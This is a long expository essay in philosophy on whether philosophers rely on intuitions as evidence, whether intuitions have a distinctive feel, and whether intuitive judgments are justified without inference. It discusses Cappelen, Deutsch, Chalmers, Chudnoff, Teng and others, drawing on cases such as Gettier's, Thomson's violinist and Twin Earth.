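Defenders of a narrower definition can answer the point about mountains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who call such a theory counterintuitive may mean only that we have extremely good reason to think it false. A commenter on the blog post *Williamson on Intuitions* (2011) replies that "that's only an intuition" is a complaint about *how* someone reached a judgment, and some ways of reaching judgments are unreliable. That is a fair point, but the critic then has to say which way is at fault. Machery can do this without defining "intuition", because his complaint is about judgments on cases that separate features which normally occur together. Williamson's argument that everyday judgment is generally trustworthy doesn't answer that complaint, since everyday judgment may be trustworthy only in the conditions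 in which we normally use it.

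## Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

Williamson dislikes the word "intuition", but he agrees that philosophers test theories against judgments about cases. Herman Cappelen also agrees, but argues in *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012) that these judgments have none of the features that theorists ascribe to intuitions. He therefore rejects Centrality, the claim that contemporary analytic philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence. Max Deutsch defends a similar conclusion in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), mainly on the grounds that philosophers give arguments for their verdicts.

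Both are describing what philosophers do, and leave open whether intuitions exist or would be good evidence if anyone used them. Nevin Climenhaga, who thinks they are wrong, explains in a piece for Oxford University Press (2019) that they agree with Williamson about what the evidence is. On their view, when a philosopher rejects a moral theory because of a case, the evidence is that someone in the case acted wrongly, not the philosopher's intuition that the person did.

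Cappelen thinks the burden of proof is on defenders of Centrality. If someone proposed that philosophers tend to eat carrots while writing about thought experiments, we would expect them to have looked into philosophers' eating habits. Likewise, people who say that philosophers rely on intuitions should tell us which parts of philosophical practice they examined, and he says none of them has done so.

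### The word and the three tests

In the first half of his book, Cappelen examines how philosophers use "intuitive" and "intuitively". He finds that they use these words for several purposes, none of which is to name a source of evidence. Sometimes "intuitively" is a hedge, like "I think" in "The train leaves at six, I think". Sometimes it marks a claim as one that people accept before they have a theory, or as the first answer that comes to mind.

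Because Kripke has just denied that the notion of an accidental property "means nothing to the ordinary man", Cappelen takes even his remark about "very heavy evidence" to mean that if a notion makes sense to people before they theorise, that is excellent evidence that it makes sense. This fits the context well. But Boghossian (2014), in *Philosophy Without Intuitions?*, notes that Kripke was already writing in 1970 as though everyone knew that philosophers appeal to intuitions and disagreed only about how much they are worth. Wittgenstein had denied in the 1930s that an act of intuition tells people how to continue a series of numbers, which suggests that he expected some readers to think it did. The description of philosophers as relying on intuitions may be older than Cappelen allows.

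Malmgren (2013), in *Philosophy Without Intuitions*, a review of the book, thinks that Cappelen spends too long on the word. Whatever philosophers call a claim, we have to see what they do with it. The second half of the book tries to do that. Cappelen doesn't define what it is to rely on an intuition. He collects three features that theorists commonly attribute to intuitive judgments and looks for them in famous texts. As Boghossian lists them, they are:

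1. *Special feel.* An intuitive judgment has a characteristic phenomenology, meaning that there is something distinctive that it is like to make it.
2. *Rock.* An intuitive judgment justifies other claims and needs no justification itself.
3. *Conceptual competence.* An intuitive judgment rests solely on the thinker's mastery of the concepts involved.

Bedrock status, which Cappelen calls Rock, is hard to observe, so he gives two signs of it. The first is that an author treats a claim as justified without inferring it from other premises, and experience plays no clear role as evidence for it. The second, which he calls evidence recalcitrance, is that an author who has arguments for a claim would still be inclined to endorse it if those arguments turned out to be bad. As a rough rule, if an author gives arguments for a claim and they play a significant part in the discussion, Cappelen takes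 that as evidence that the claim is not Rock there.

A judgment could have one of the three features without being an intuition, so finding one would not prove Centrality. But Cappelen holds that if a judgment has none of them, this is strong evidence that the author isn't appealing to an intuition. He meant the test to be generous to his opponents, since a judgment needs only one feature to pass, but it is generous only if the list includes the feature that distinguishes intuitions from other judgments.

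### The violinist and Mr. Truetemp

Cappelen applied the test to cases that philosophers widely regard as standard examples of appeals to intuition. One is Burge's article about a man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, in which Cappelen found no such appeal.

In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Thomson asks the reader to imagine waking up in a hospital bed, connected to a famous violinist. He has a fatal kidney disease, and because only the reader has the right blood type, a society of music lovers has kidnapped the reader and plugged him into the reader's kidneys. If the reader unplugs him within nine months, he will die. Thomson's target is the argument that abortion is wrong because a fetus is a person and a person's right to life outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in her body. The same reasoning seems to imply that the reader must stay connected to the violinist.

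On Cappelen's reading, justification does not stop at the reaction to this story. Readers sense that something has gone wrong with the argument against abortion, and it takes a long series of further arguments to work out what. Cappelen adds that we obviously use a great deal of ordinary knowledge when we judge whether it is all right to kidnap people and attach them to violinists. One example he suggested in the book is that being confined in this way would be very unpleasant.

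Jonathan Weinberg, an experimental philosopher, objected that Cappelen's reading makes Thomson's argument a bad one. If she could justify her verdict by saying that the confinement would be unpleasant, he argued, she could have said the same about an unwanted pregnancy and left out the violinist. Her opponents would not have accepted that argument, which is why she needed the story. Cappelen grants that her argument needs more support, but says that every interesting philosophical claim does.

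Weinberg has the stronger case in this exchange, and Thomson's wording supports it. She writes that she imagines her readers would find it outrageous to be told they must stay plugged in, and that this suggests something is wrong with the argument. That looks very much like treating their reaction as evidence, though it is one sentence in one article.

Keith Lehrer's Mr. Truetemp has a device in his head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He doesn't know the device is there. One day the thought that it is 104 degrees occurs to him, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees. This verdict counts against externalism, the view that the right kind of connection between a belief and the facts is enough for knowledge, even if the believer is unaware of it.

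Cappelen points out that Lehrer gives reasons for his verdict that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. Truetemp can't say where his thoughts about the temperature come from and is unaware that they are reliable. Lehrer writes that he "does not, consequently, know" the temperature, and "consequently" normally introduces a conclusion. Boghossian replies that if Lehrer already took himself to know that correct information isn't enough for knowledge, he didn't need an elaborate piece of science fiction. In Boghossian's view, Lehrer sees that Truetemp doesn't know and then diagnoses why. Weinberg compares Lehrer's remarks to telling someone what to look for through a microscope.

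Cappelen is right about the grammar. But on his reading, Lehrer's argument needs the premise that people can't know something if they have no idea whether their thoughts about it are reliable. Lehrer's externalist opponents reject that premise, so the story would add nothing to his argument against them. On Boghossian's reading, the story could change an externalist's mind, which is presumably why Lehrer told it.

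### Deutsch on Gettier's reasons

Deutsch reads Gettier much as Cappelen reads Lehrer. Gettier says it is clear that Smith doesn't know that the successful candidate has ten coins. He follows this with the word "for" and a remark about whose coins Smith counted, which Deutsch takes to be Gettier's argument for the verdict. If Deutsch is right, anyone who doubts the verdict should examine the argument, and it doesn't matter how many people share the verdict.

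The argument needs another premise linking the facts about the coins to a lack of knowledge. It would be too strong to say that people know something only if their reasons for believing it include what makes it true. We know from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow, but past sunrises won't make it rise. Epistemologists have spent sixty years looking for a better premise, and most have continued to accept the verdict. It is hard to believe that their confidence in it came from a premise none of them could state, unless they knew it tacitly.

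A philosopher who defends a verdict by appeal to a premise must also say why we should accept the premise. If the answer is that it seems true, the philosopher is still relying on an intuition, but about the premise instead of the verdict. Deutsch can reply that in every subject we eventually reach premises for which we have no further argument, and nobody concludes that chemists rely on intuitions. But when chemists run out of arguments, they can usually point to an observation. Deutsch needs to say what philosophers can point to, or else accept that such premises have no support.

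### Having an argument and an intuition

Philosophers can find a claim intuitive and also argue for it, so the fact that they give an argument doesn't show that they aren't relying on intuition. Similarly, a woman who sees that it is raining may also argue that it must be, since everyone in the street has an umbrella up, but this doesn't show that she isn't relying on her eyes. Bengson makes this point about intuition, and Michael Devitt has pressed it against both Cappelen and Deutsch. According to Bengson, an argument can support an intuition, explain it, or help a reader to have it. Weinberg adds that an argument can protect an intuition from doubt. When Thomson reported that everyone she had asked agreed about the surgeon, she may have been guarding against the suspicion that her own reaction was peculiar.

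Cappelen accepts that all this is possible, but he asks for evidence that it happens. He wants his critics to describe a role that intuitions play in philosophy, give signs by which we can recognise it, and show texts that have those signs. This is a reasonable request, but Cappelen's own rule treats the presence of arguments as evidence that a claim isn't Rock. If philosophers often argue for claims that they also find intuitive, the presence of arguments is very little evidence of whether they are relying on intuitions, so the critics' point weakens his case even if it doesn't prove theirs.

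### Did Cappelen test for the right thing?

Weinberg thinks that nobody in the literature believes in Rock as Cappelen uses the term. For example, Cappelen denies that Stewart Cohen's verdicts on cases about lottery tickets are Rock, because people question the cases and find them puzzling as soon as they hear them. By that standard hardly any belief would be Rock, since philosophers have found even "I exist" puzzling. Cappelen answers that he never said Rock had to be beyond doubt, and that his rule gives only defeasible evidence.

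Weinberg proposes a different test. On his account, philosophers treat the verdict on a case as something everyone in the discussion already has good reason to accept, even though the reason doesn't seem to come from perception, memory or another familiar source. Intuition would be whatever supplies that reason. A text therefore doesn't appeal to intuition if its author doesn't endorse the verdict, if the verdict has an ordinary justification, or if the author argues for it without tacitly relying on anything intuitive. Cappelen agrees that these are the right ways to show that a text doesn't rely on intuition, but complains that experimental philosophers have never ruled out these possibilities before conducting their surveys.

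Chalmers (2014), in *Intuitions in philosophy*, finds it fairly obvious that many philosophers, including himself, appeal to intuitions. He doubts that the three features capture what philosophers ordinarily mean by the word, and proposes a minimal notion. Roughly, a claim is intuitive if we are entitled to assert it in a discussion and that entitlement doesn't come from an argument or from a source such as perception. This notion doesn't require a special feel or a theory of concepts.

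Chalmers also points out that a lack of textual evidence for Centrality is not textual evidence against it, since authors don't usually write down what justifies their premises. He proposes that we consider which arguments for a conclusion would be good, whether or not anyone has published them, and says we will find that some need premises with no inferential support. Cappelen replies that this shows how philosophers could argue, not how they do. If Chalmers invented a good new argument for one of Quine's conclusions, that wouldn't show that Quine had used it.

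Cappelen also thinks Chalmers's minimal notion covers the wrong claims. Most people have no evidence about whether Tottenham is bigger than Oxford, but that doesn't make it intuitive that Tottenham is bigger. Chalmers can add that an intuitive claim must seem obviously true, but Cappelen says this brings back the special feel he had already looked for and failed to find. The notion also leaves out the principle that every condition picks out a set, which philosophers call intuitive but are not entitled to assert because they know it is false.

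The example about sets is a good objection to Chalmers's definition. The example about obviousness is weaker, because something can seem obvious without any particular feel. Chalmers is right that original texts are not the only evidence. He suggests looking at textbooks, which often present these cases as appeals to intuition. Cappelen dismisses such summaries as sloppy copies, but Boghossian asks why the originals should count for more than the way philosophers have taught them. If Centrality is about what contemporary philosophers do, and most of them learned the method of cases from textbooks, then what the textbooks teach is surely relevant.

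Malmgren makes the most damaging criticism, that Cappelen's three features come from disputed theories about what intuitions are and how they justify beliefs, and are not neutral descriptions of intuitions. Showing that nothing in philosophy fits those theories might show only that the theories are wrong. Similarly, refuting every current theory of dreaming would not show that nobody dreams.

Malmgren would start with examples, such as the judgment that Smith doesn't know or the judgment that one may unplug the violinist. She suggests that these judgments share a role. A philosopher is testing a claim that two properties go together, such as being knowledge and being justified true belief. The reader isn't told outright whether Smith knows, but comes to believe that he has a justified true belief and doesn't know. The reader can't easily tell why this is the right thing to believe, but uses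 it to reject the claim. For Malmgren, this is what it is to treat an intuition as evidence.

Centrality is almost certainly true in her sense, but much less interesting, because it leaves open whether the judgment rests on perception, inference or something else. Cappelen could accept nearly all of it, since he too thinks that the justification for such judgments is often hidden from the person who makes them. Their remaining disagreement is partly about whether such judgments should be called "intuitions".

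Weatherson (2014, *Centrality and Marginalisation*) is more sympathetic to Cappelen's book. He argues that mastery of concepts can't tell us whether it is permissible to eat whales, so if philosophers had no other evidence, much of moral and political philosophy would not count as philosophy. But he thinks that fast reactions that need no initial justification do play a part in philosophy. He cites Lewis, who asks readers to be naive and listen afresh to the sentence "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error." Cappelen replies that Lewis is asking people to put aside their theories, which may take a long time, and that no rule of philosophy requires them to answer within thirty seconds.

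### Twin Earth

Boghossian tries to meet Cappelen's request for a famous text that passes one of Cappelen's own tests. He offers Hilary Putnam's story about Oscar, who lives on Earth and knows no chemistry. Oscar has an exact duplicate, whom Boghossian calls Toscar, on a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes is not H₂O. Philosophers used to think that the meaning of a speaker's words depends only on facts about that speaker, and that meaning determines what the words apply to. On that view, "water" applies to the same things when Oscar and Toscar use it. Putnam judged that it doesn't.

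Boghossian argues that nobody could see or hear that this verdict is true, and that Putnam could not have inferred it from the accepted theory of meaning, which implies the opposite. Putnam therefore treated the verdict as justified without experience or inference, which is Cappelen's first sign of Rock. Boghossian adds that the verdict surprised him. He tried to resist it and says he despises it "even to this day", but he keeps feeling compelled by it.

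Cappelen, in *Reply to Boghossian, Brogaard and Richard*, distinguishes what justifies Putnam's verdict about Twin Earth from what Putnam took to justify it. Only the second bears on Centrality. He finds that Putnam stipulates part of the verdict when he describes the planet, and doesn't seem to think he needs intuition to support the rest. Cappelen also denies that philosophers always side with the verdict against their theories, since D. H. Mellor and Tim Crane rejected Putnam's conclusion. In response to the thousands of approving citations, he points out that Putnam was famous and worked at a prestigious university, and that joining his movement was a good way to get published.

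Mellor and Crane show that philosophers can resist Putnam's verdict, but defenders of intuition don't need it to be irresistible. Ambition may well explain why some philosophers cite the verdict, but it doesn't explain why Boghossian accepts it, since he would rather have kept the old theory. Cappelen's best reply to Boghossian is that people's tacit knowledge of how words work justifies the verdict. If he is right, the verdict does rest on experience, but the evidence for this comes from a theory about minds and language, not from Putnam's text.

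### Explaining what philosophers do

Climenhaga looks at three general habits of philosophers rather than at individual texts. Philosophers tend to believe what they find intuitive. When an intuition conflicts with their theory, they try to explain why the claim seems true if it is false. And they reject a theory more confidently when they have several counterexamples of different kinds. He argues that the best explanation of these habits is that philosophers use intuitions as evidence.

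Philosophers' habit of collecting counterexamples is the strongest evidence that they rely on intuitions. If the evidence against defining knowledge as justified true belief is the fact that Smith doesn't know, then that one fact refutes the definition, and further counterexamples add nothing. But if the evidence is a fallible intuition, it makes sense to collect varied counterexamples, so that the same mistake is unlikely to affect every intuition. A defender of Cappelen can reply that philosophers are only checking their facts, as an accountant adds up a column twice. That is true, but it implies that they treat their own verdicts as fallible signs of the facts, which is close to what Climenhaga says.

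Cappelen, by contrast, thinks philosophers took up the habit of explaining intuitions away because they believed Centrality, and he considers the habit a waste of time. He may be right that they should drop it, but his explanation implies that many philosophers now behave as though a contrary intuition needed an answer. If Centrality was false but believing it changed how philosophers work, it may have become partly true.

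James Andow offers a rival explanation of why philosophers use cases, respect intuitions and organise debates around dilemmas. He imagines an early philosopher who wants others to understand her thoughts but doesn't try to persuade them of anything. She would still describe cases, start from what her listeners already think, and point out where their ordinary beliefs conflict. Philosophers today do try to persuade each other, but they may still use these practices only to make ideas clear.

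One of Andow's examples comes from Adam Elga, who says that he would adopt his weather forecaster's opinion about rain, but not if she were drunk or didn't know that he had been seeding the clouds. We can take these cases either as evidence for a rule about when to defer to experts or as illustrations of it. Andow claims only that his explanation is available to people who deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence, not that it is the best one.

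Andow's view that cases explain a position rather than persuade people of it works well for Elga but badly for Gettier. Philosophers already understood the definition of knowledge as justified true belief before Gettier published his cases in 1963. His cases made them stop believing it, so the cases did more than explain it. Andow can reply that something else persuaded them, but then he has to say what it was.

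Tomasz Herok argues for a narrower claim about ethics. He accepts that moral philosophers often use intuitions to clarify, discover and persuade, and that they often use an intuition's content as a premise. But he says that when they justify a conclusion, they never treat the *state* of having an intuition as evidence that its content is true.

Some moral philosophers have defended conclusions that nearly everyone finds repugnant. David Benatar, for example, thinks it is always wrong to have children. But he also tries to explain why people find this so hard to accept, which he would not need to do if their reaction had no weight as evidence. Herok could reply that Benatar is only trying to persuade them, and it is hard to see how we could tell from the text alone whether he also treats their reaction as evidence.

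Ramsey (2019), in *Intuitions as Evidence Facilitators*, suggests that each side is partly right. On this view, philosophers depend on intuitive judgments in most famous thought experiments because something else can't serve as evidence without them, but the judgments are not themselves evidence. Similarly, a nurse treats a thermometer reading, not her seeing it, as evidence of a fever, but she couldn't use the reading without seeing it. This fits both Gettier, who writes about Smith and not about his own mind, and the habits Climenhaga describes, since a nurse who doubts her eyesight will check the reading again.

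### What would follow for the status of intuitions

Even if Cappelen is right that no philosopher has ever treated a verdict about a case as justified without further support, some verdicts may be justified that way. Philosophers can be wrong about what justifies their claims, or may never have thought about it. And if philosophers do rely on intuitions, that doesn't show that intuitions deserve any trust, just as astrologers' reliance on the positions of the planets doesn't show that those positions are good evidence.

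Chalmers argues that chains of justification must end somewhere, plausibly in premises with no inferential support. Cappelen doesn't deny this, but he says philosophers' cases are the wrong place to look for such premises, because the verdicts are typically puzzling and depend on a good deal of other information. If he is right, Gettier's verdict that Smith lacks knowledge needs support like any other claim, and a philosopher who can't supply it can't reply that justification has to stop somewhere. Whether he is right about this verdict depends on how people actually reach it, and we can't learn that by reading Gettier more closely.

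Cappelen's claim that experimental philosophy rests on a mistake doesn't follow from his account of philosophers' evidence. He says that the evidence against a theory of reference, for instance, is a fact about what a name refers to, not the fact that people think it refers to that, and that surveys of what people think are therefore irrelevant. (In a footnote, he says that he no longer thinks this is exactly the right way to put his criticism.) But someone who reads the time from a clock doesn't argue from premises about her eyesight, and she would still have reason to doubt her reading if she learned that she often mistook threes for eights. Likewise, if surveys showed that people's verdicts about Smith in Gettier's cases depended on something irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the cases, philosophers would have a reason to doubt that Smith lacks knowledge, even if no philosopher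 had ever offered an intuition as evidence.

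## Whether intuitions have a distinctive feel

Cappelen treated a special feel as one mark of an intuition and looked for signs of it in philosophers' texts. Looking for the feel in one's own experience is more direct, but the philosophers who have done this disagree about what they found.

Everyone agrees that people who consider Smith and his coins may picture the coins, run through the story in inner speech, or enjoy having spotted the trick. They also understand the proposition that Smith lacks knowledge, and feel inclined to believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether the intuition has a phenomenal character of its own, beyond all this. An experience's phenomenal character is what it is like to have it, which is different for seeing red and seeing green.

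### Trying one of De Morgan's laws

Readers can test the claim on Bealer's example. In symbols, where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ↔ means "if and only if", the law is:

¬(P ∧ Q) ↔ (¬P ∨ ¬Q)

In words, P and Q are not both true if and only if at least one of them is false. Anyone who finds this too familiar can try a variation:

¬(P ∨ ¬Q) ↔ (¬P ∧ Q)

At first this may seem neither true nor false. It helps to let P be "the shop is open" and Q be "the lights are on". The left side then means "it is false that either the shop is open or the lights are off", and the right side means "the shop is shut and the lights are on". At some point the formula will probably start to seem true, and for Bealer this seeming is the intuition.

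Several things change at once when the formula comes to seem true. A reader who has only glanced at it may not yet understand it, so understanding and the inclination to believe may arrive at about the same time as the seeming. To show that the seeming is a further experience, we would have to keep the understanding and the inclination fixed and vary only the seeming. Bealer's memory that 25 squared is 625 comes closer, because he understood and believed it without its seeming true to him. But that is one man's report about himself, and it concerns a different proposition.

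### Phenomenal contrast

Philosophers approach such questions with a general method called phenomenal contrast. They describe two situations that differ, as nearly as possible, only in some mental feature. If the experience of being in them would differ, they infer that the feature contributes to experience, since this seems the best explanation. In Galen Strawson's example, a Frenchman called Jacques and an Englishman called Jack listen to the same news in French. Only Jacques understands it, and Strawson concludes that understanding is a kind of experience.

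Chudnoff (2015), in *Phenomenal Contrast Arguments for Cognitive Phenomenology*, applies the method to intuition with this claim:

If a < 1, then 2 − 2a > 0.

You can consider the claim that if a is less than 1, then 2 − 2a is greater than 0, without "seeing" that it is true. You can also see how a's being less than 1 keeps 2a below 2, so subtracting 2a from 2 leaves a positive number. This is a better comparison than the one between the two circles and the four-sided figure because both cases involve the same proposition.

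Chudnoff doubts that a difference alone proves much. Jacques may hear the sounds as divided into words, or picture the events in the news, and a critic can say that these sensory experiences account for the whole difference. Someone who sees that the inequality holds may likewise picture a quantity shrinking.

He therefore adds that the difference is the same as with the two circles, in that you seem to be aware of what makes the claim true. Here, what makes the claim true is an abstract fact, and he argues that no combination of sights, sounds and bodily sensations could make you seem to be aware of one. He concludes that the intuition must contribute an experience of its own.

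The argument depends on that description, which Chudnoff defends partly by comparing it with rivals. He argues that the feel can't be only relief from tension, because a relaxing pill could relieve your tension while you were still puzzled, and that it can't be a general feeling of getting something, because you also have that feeling when you get a joke.

The closest rival view is that the inequality simply seems true. Chudnoff answers with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. After a few examples (8 = 3 + 5, 10 = 5 + 5, 12 = 5 + 7), the conjecture starts to seem true, but you never seem to see what makes it true.

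The example separates two experiences, but it creates a difficulty for Chudnoff's account of philosophical intuitions. Chudnoff (2010) argues in *The nature of intuitive justification* that many of them involve this seeming awareness. Yet Gettier's readers can't say what stops Smith from knowing, and in that respect their verdict looks more like Goldbach's conjecture than like the inequality.

### Two objections to the method

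Koksvik (2015), in *Phenomenal Contrast*, criticizes the inference from a difference in experience to an explanation of that difference. In his example, someone tries to persuade a doubter that seeing green feels different from seeing red by asking them to imagine watching a green cinema screen, closing their eyes, and opening them to a red one. The whole experience would clearly be different, and the change of colour looks like the best explanation.

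But people's mental states change constantly. Between the two screens, the doubter's attention will have shifted, a mood will have passed, and an ache will have come or gone. Everyone accepts that such things affect what an experience is like, so any of them could explain why there is *some* difference. We can stipulate that only the colour changes, but when Koksvik tries to imagine this, the situation becomes so alien that he no longer has any view about it. We also can't rely on remembering such a pair of situations, because we barely notice most of these changes.

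Koksvik accepts that red and green differ in feel, but he thinks we knew this without the argument. He also believes that intuitions have a feel, and he allows philosophers to use contrasts to point to an experience that their readers may then recognise.

An obvious reply is to repeat the comparison, since passing aches and moods can't explain a difference that appears every time we see that something is true. Koksvik answers that we don't remember experiences well enough to be sure the difference is the same each time. He adds that even a constant difference might come from something that always accompanies the experience, as when a pleasant green always lifts the mood slightly and a garish red always lowers it.

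This suggestion is far-fetched for colours but quite plausible for intuitions. Seeing why an inequality holds nearly always brings a little satisfaction, so we could not learn by repeating the experience whether the feel belongs to the intuition or to the satisfaction.

Cohen and Fulkerson (2025), in *A new obstacle for phenomenal contrast*, question the earlier assumption that the difference is one of feel. When you see that the inequality holds, you acquire a belief and can tell that you have acquired it. You could therefore report a difference between before and after even if the two felt the same. Cohen and Fulkerson rely on Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness, in which information is available for thought and report, and phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like.

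Someone might reply that any difference we can notice is a difference in what our experience is like. But then being 80 per cent confident of something would feel different from being 90 per cent confident, simply because we can tell which we are. Cohen and Fulkerson say that on this understanding it would be trivial that thoughts have a feel, and nobody would need contrast arguments to show it.

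Uriah Kriegel tried to answer this kind of doubt with the case of Zoe, a mathematician who has no sensations, emotions, pleasure or pain. When Zoe suddenly sees how a proof must go, it is hard to understand how that could be nothing more than neural activity. Kriegel takes such puzzlement to be the mark of phenomenal character. Cohen and Fulkerson reply that intelligence and curiosity can seem just as puzzling. Chudnoff believes intuitions have a distinctive feel but also rejects the argument, because he thinks we are usually puzzled by such a state only after we have noticed what it is like.

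Cohen and Fulkerson leave open whether a contrast argument can succeed, but they want evidence from controlled experiments, which is reasonable. They also suspect that the interesting notion of phenomenal character involves something "sensuous". Defenders of intuition say that its feel is not sensory, so requiring a sensuous quality comes close to ruling out the defenders' claim by definition.

### People who find nothing

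Williamson reported in 2007 that he noticed no distinctive feel when he considered Gettier's case: "I am aware of no intellectual seeming beyond my conscious inclination to believe" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Richard Manning, discussing Chudnoff's book *Intuition*, accepts that perceptual experience has a phenomenal character but finds it less clear that intuition does.

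Williamson does describe his inclination as *conscious*, which is close to Koksvik's conscious push towards belief, so the two may disagree less than they appear to. Williamson's report is a bigger problem for Chudnoff and Bengson, whose accounts require more than a push.

According to the encyclopedia, defenders ought to explain why people like Williamson are mistaken and, ideally, help them find the experience. Chudnoff and Koksvik have both tried to do this by carefully describing what to look for. They might ask Williamson to compare the inequality with Goldbach's conjecture, or to consider Bengson's Dr Jones, who is still drawn to a theory that no longer strikes him as true. If Williamson recognises a difference between Jones's state and his own response to Smith, he has apparently found more than an inclination. But he can reply that the two inclinations differ only in their causes,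 since Jones's comes from a wish and his own from an ability to tell who knows what.

Introspection alone cannot settle whether intuitions have a distinctive feel. Koksvik recounts a meeting of experimental psychologists at which Edward Titchener exclaimed that anyone could see that green is neither yellowish nor bluish. Edwin Holt replied that green is obviously a yellow-blue, exactly as blue as it is yellow. If trained observers could disagree like this about green, we should not put much weight on anyone's report of whether something as fleeting as an intuition has a distinctive feel.

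McGahhey and van Leeuwen take an intermediate position in *Interpreting intuitions*. They argue that many responses to thought experiments are conscious but do not have a proposition as their content. These responses are more like twinges or murky feelings, which we then have to interpret. On this view, Gettier's readers may feel only that something is off, and "Smith does not know" is their interpretation of that feeling. This would explain why some philosophers find a distinctive feel while Williamson finds nothing that presents a proposition as true. It would also mean that we cannot tell what to believe from the feel alone.

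### A signal of ease

Psychologists have studied feelings of roughly this kind. People constantly monitor their own thinking, mostly without noticing, which produces feelings such as having a word on the tip of the tongue. *The Epistemic Insignificance of Phenomenal Force* (Teng 2024) describes several of the experiments. In 1990, Bruce Whittlesea and colleagues varied how easily people could take in what they saw. The easier items tended to feel familiar, even when they were new.

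In 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues did something similar for reasoning. They asked people to assume that statements such as "If a car has run out of gas, then it will stall" were true, and then to judge inferences from them. For example, people judged whether a car that has run out of gas will stall, and whether a car that has stalled has run out of gas, which does not follow because cars can stall for other reasons.

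People gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and could then take as long as they liked to reconsider. Faster first answers tended to feel more right. When an answer felt less right, people spent longer reconsidering and were more likely to change it. The feeling of rightness therefore seems to depend partly on how easily an answer comes, and to help people decide whether to think again.

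This suggests a deflationary explanation of the De Morgan's law example. The shop and its lights make the formula easy to follow, and the reader experiences this ease as a feeling that the formula is right, then takes the feeling for insight into its truth.

The explanation is attractive because it relies on a feeling we already have reason to think exists. But Thompson's experiments measured how right an answer felt, not whether some further experience accompanied it. Ease and confidence also do not seem to be enough for an intuition. The answer to 25 squared presumably came to Bealer quickly and with confidence, yet he said he had no intuition of it.

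Chudnoff admits that the rival account does better if the feeling of getting it is about a particular sentence. He still thinks the account leaves out how seeing that the inequality holds resembles looking into a mailbox and seeing the mail. This will persuade people who notice the resemblance, but Williamson does not notice it.

### Whether the feel justifies anything

Even if intuitions have a distinctive feel, it might have nothing to do with why they justify beliefs. Teng argues for a similar view of perception. Many philosophers think that seeing an apple justifies us in believing it is there because seeing, unlike daydreaming, comes with a feeling of assurance that things are as they appear, which they call phenomenal force. Teng thinks this feeling is separate from seeing and arises when the mind's monitoring classifies an experience as probably coming from outside.

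Some of the evidence dates from 1910, when C. W. Perky asked people to visualise objects such as a banana or a leaf while looking at a spot where she was secretly projecting faint pictures. Their descriptions closely matched the pictures, but they thought they were imagining everything. They seem to have seen the pictures without any feeling of assurance.

The reverse happens to people with schizophrenia who hear voices and take them to be real. They also tend to misremember their own ideas as having come from elsewhere. Teng tentatively suggests that a single faulty monitoring mechanism is responsible for both.

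If Teng is right, the feeling of assurance is about our own minds, and its content is something like "this is a genuine perception". An experience can directly justify only beliefs close to its content. Seeing a giraffe, for example, might directly justify believing that there is an animal there, but not that there is an octopus. So the feeling of assurance could directly justify only a belief about our own experience. It could support the belief that there is an apple only indirectly, much as a weather app showing 73 degrees supports a belief about the temperature only if we also have reason to trust the app.

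Defenders can reply that seeing and assurance merge into one experience about the apple. Teng answers that merely being conscious of two things together does not make their support direct. People who read the app while consciously remembering that it is reliable still depend on both the reading and the memory. And when somebody watches other people eating chocolate and craves some, we don't suppose that a new kind of experience emerges. But defenders never thought that the seeing and the assurance were two things, so Teng's reply is only as strong as the evidence that they are separate.

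Teng does not discuss intuition, but the argument could be a bigger problem for intuition than for perception. If the feeling of assurance does not justify our beliefs about apples, other features of seeing may do so. Without its distinctive feel, though, the intuition that Smith does not know is only the thought that he doesn't and an inclination to believe it. Something else would have to justify the belief, such as the competence Ludwig describes or the everyday skill Williamson describes.

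Chudnoff seems better placed than Huemer to resist Teng's objection, because the feel he describes is a seeming awareness of circles or numbers, not a feeling of assurance. But according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his definition requires it to seem to people that *their experience* is making them aware of what makes the claim true. That is partly about their own minds, so Teng could raise the same objection.

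Philipp Berghofer, in the journal dialectica (2021), argues that the feel of an intuition provides justification. He begins with cases of people learning to see something new. In one experiment, people judged whether two line segments were exactly in line. After 2,000 to 2,500 judgments, the smallest misalignment they could detect had shrunk by about 40 per cent. Berghofer says that someone who at first sees one straight line and later sees the break gains a new experience and, with it, a new justification. He concludes that the feel of the experience provides the justification, and that the same is true when people learn to have new intuitions.

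But the people in the experiment also became more accurate. A reliabilist can say that their accuracy justifies their later beliefs, and the example doesn't count against this. We need a case that has the feel without the accuracy, and Teng provides one by adapting Thompson's experiment. Suppose you know that your car has stalled, infer that it has run out of gas, and the inference feels right to you. Teng reports that Huemer is willing to say that this feeling justifies your conclusion. If, like most people, you find it hard to believe that a bad inference could justify its conclusion just by feeling right, you should also doubt that the feeling is what justifies the conclusions of good inferences.

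## Whether intuitive judgments are justified without inference

The people in Thompson's experiment who concluded that a stalled car had run out of gas drew a bad inference. Readers who judge that Smith, in Gettier's example, lacks knowledge don't seem to themselves to be inferring anything. Many philosophers conclude that this judgment has non-inferential justification. But people often infer things without noticing, and "non-inferential" can mean several different things.

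### The wet street

A woman sees in the morning that the street is wet and at once believes that it rained in the night. Some people would call this belief non-inferential only because she didn't consciously reason her way to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many psychologists and some philosophers treat intuitions as beliefs that don't come from any inference the believer is conscious of or could discover by introspection.

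Her justification for believing that it had rained, however, depends on her being justified in believing that the street is wet. If she found out that she had been looking at shiny new tar, she would no longer be justified in believing that it had rained. If she found out instead that the council had washed the street, she would give up that belief but still be justified in believing that the street was wet. Her belief about the rain therefore has inferential justification, even though she did no conscious reasoning.

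Philosophers sometimes call a claim non-inferential because it needs no argument in a discussion, as Chalmers does in his minimal notion of the intuitive. But whether a claim needs an argument depends on who is listening. Suppose a woman infers from the wet street that it has rained. Her husband agrees without asking for an argument, but a neighbour who had seen the street-cleaning lorry would want one. Conversely, a man with a headache has non-inferential justification for believing that he has one, but he may need an argument if his friends suspect him of making an excuse to miss a party.

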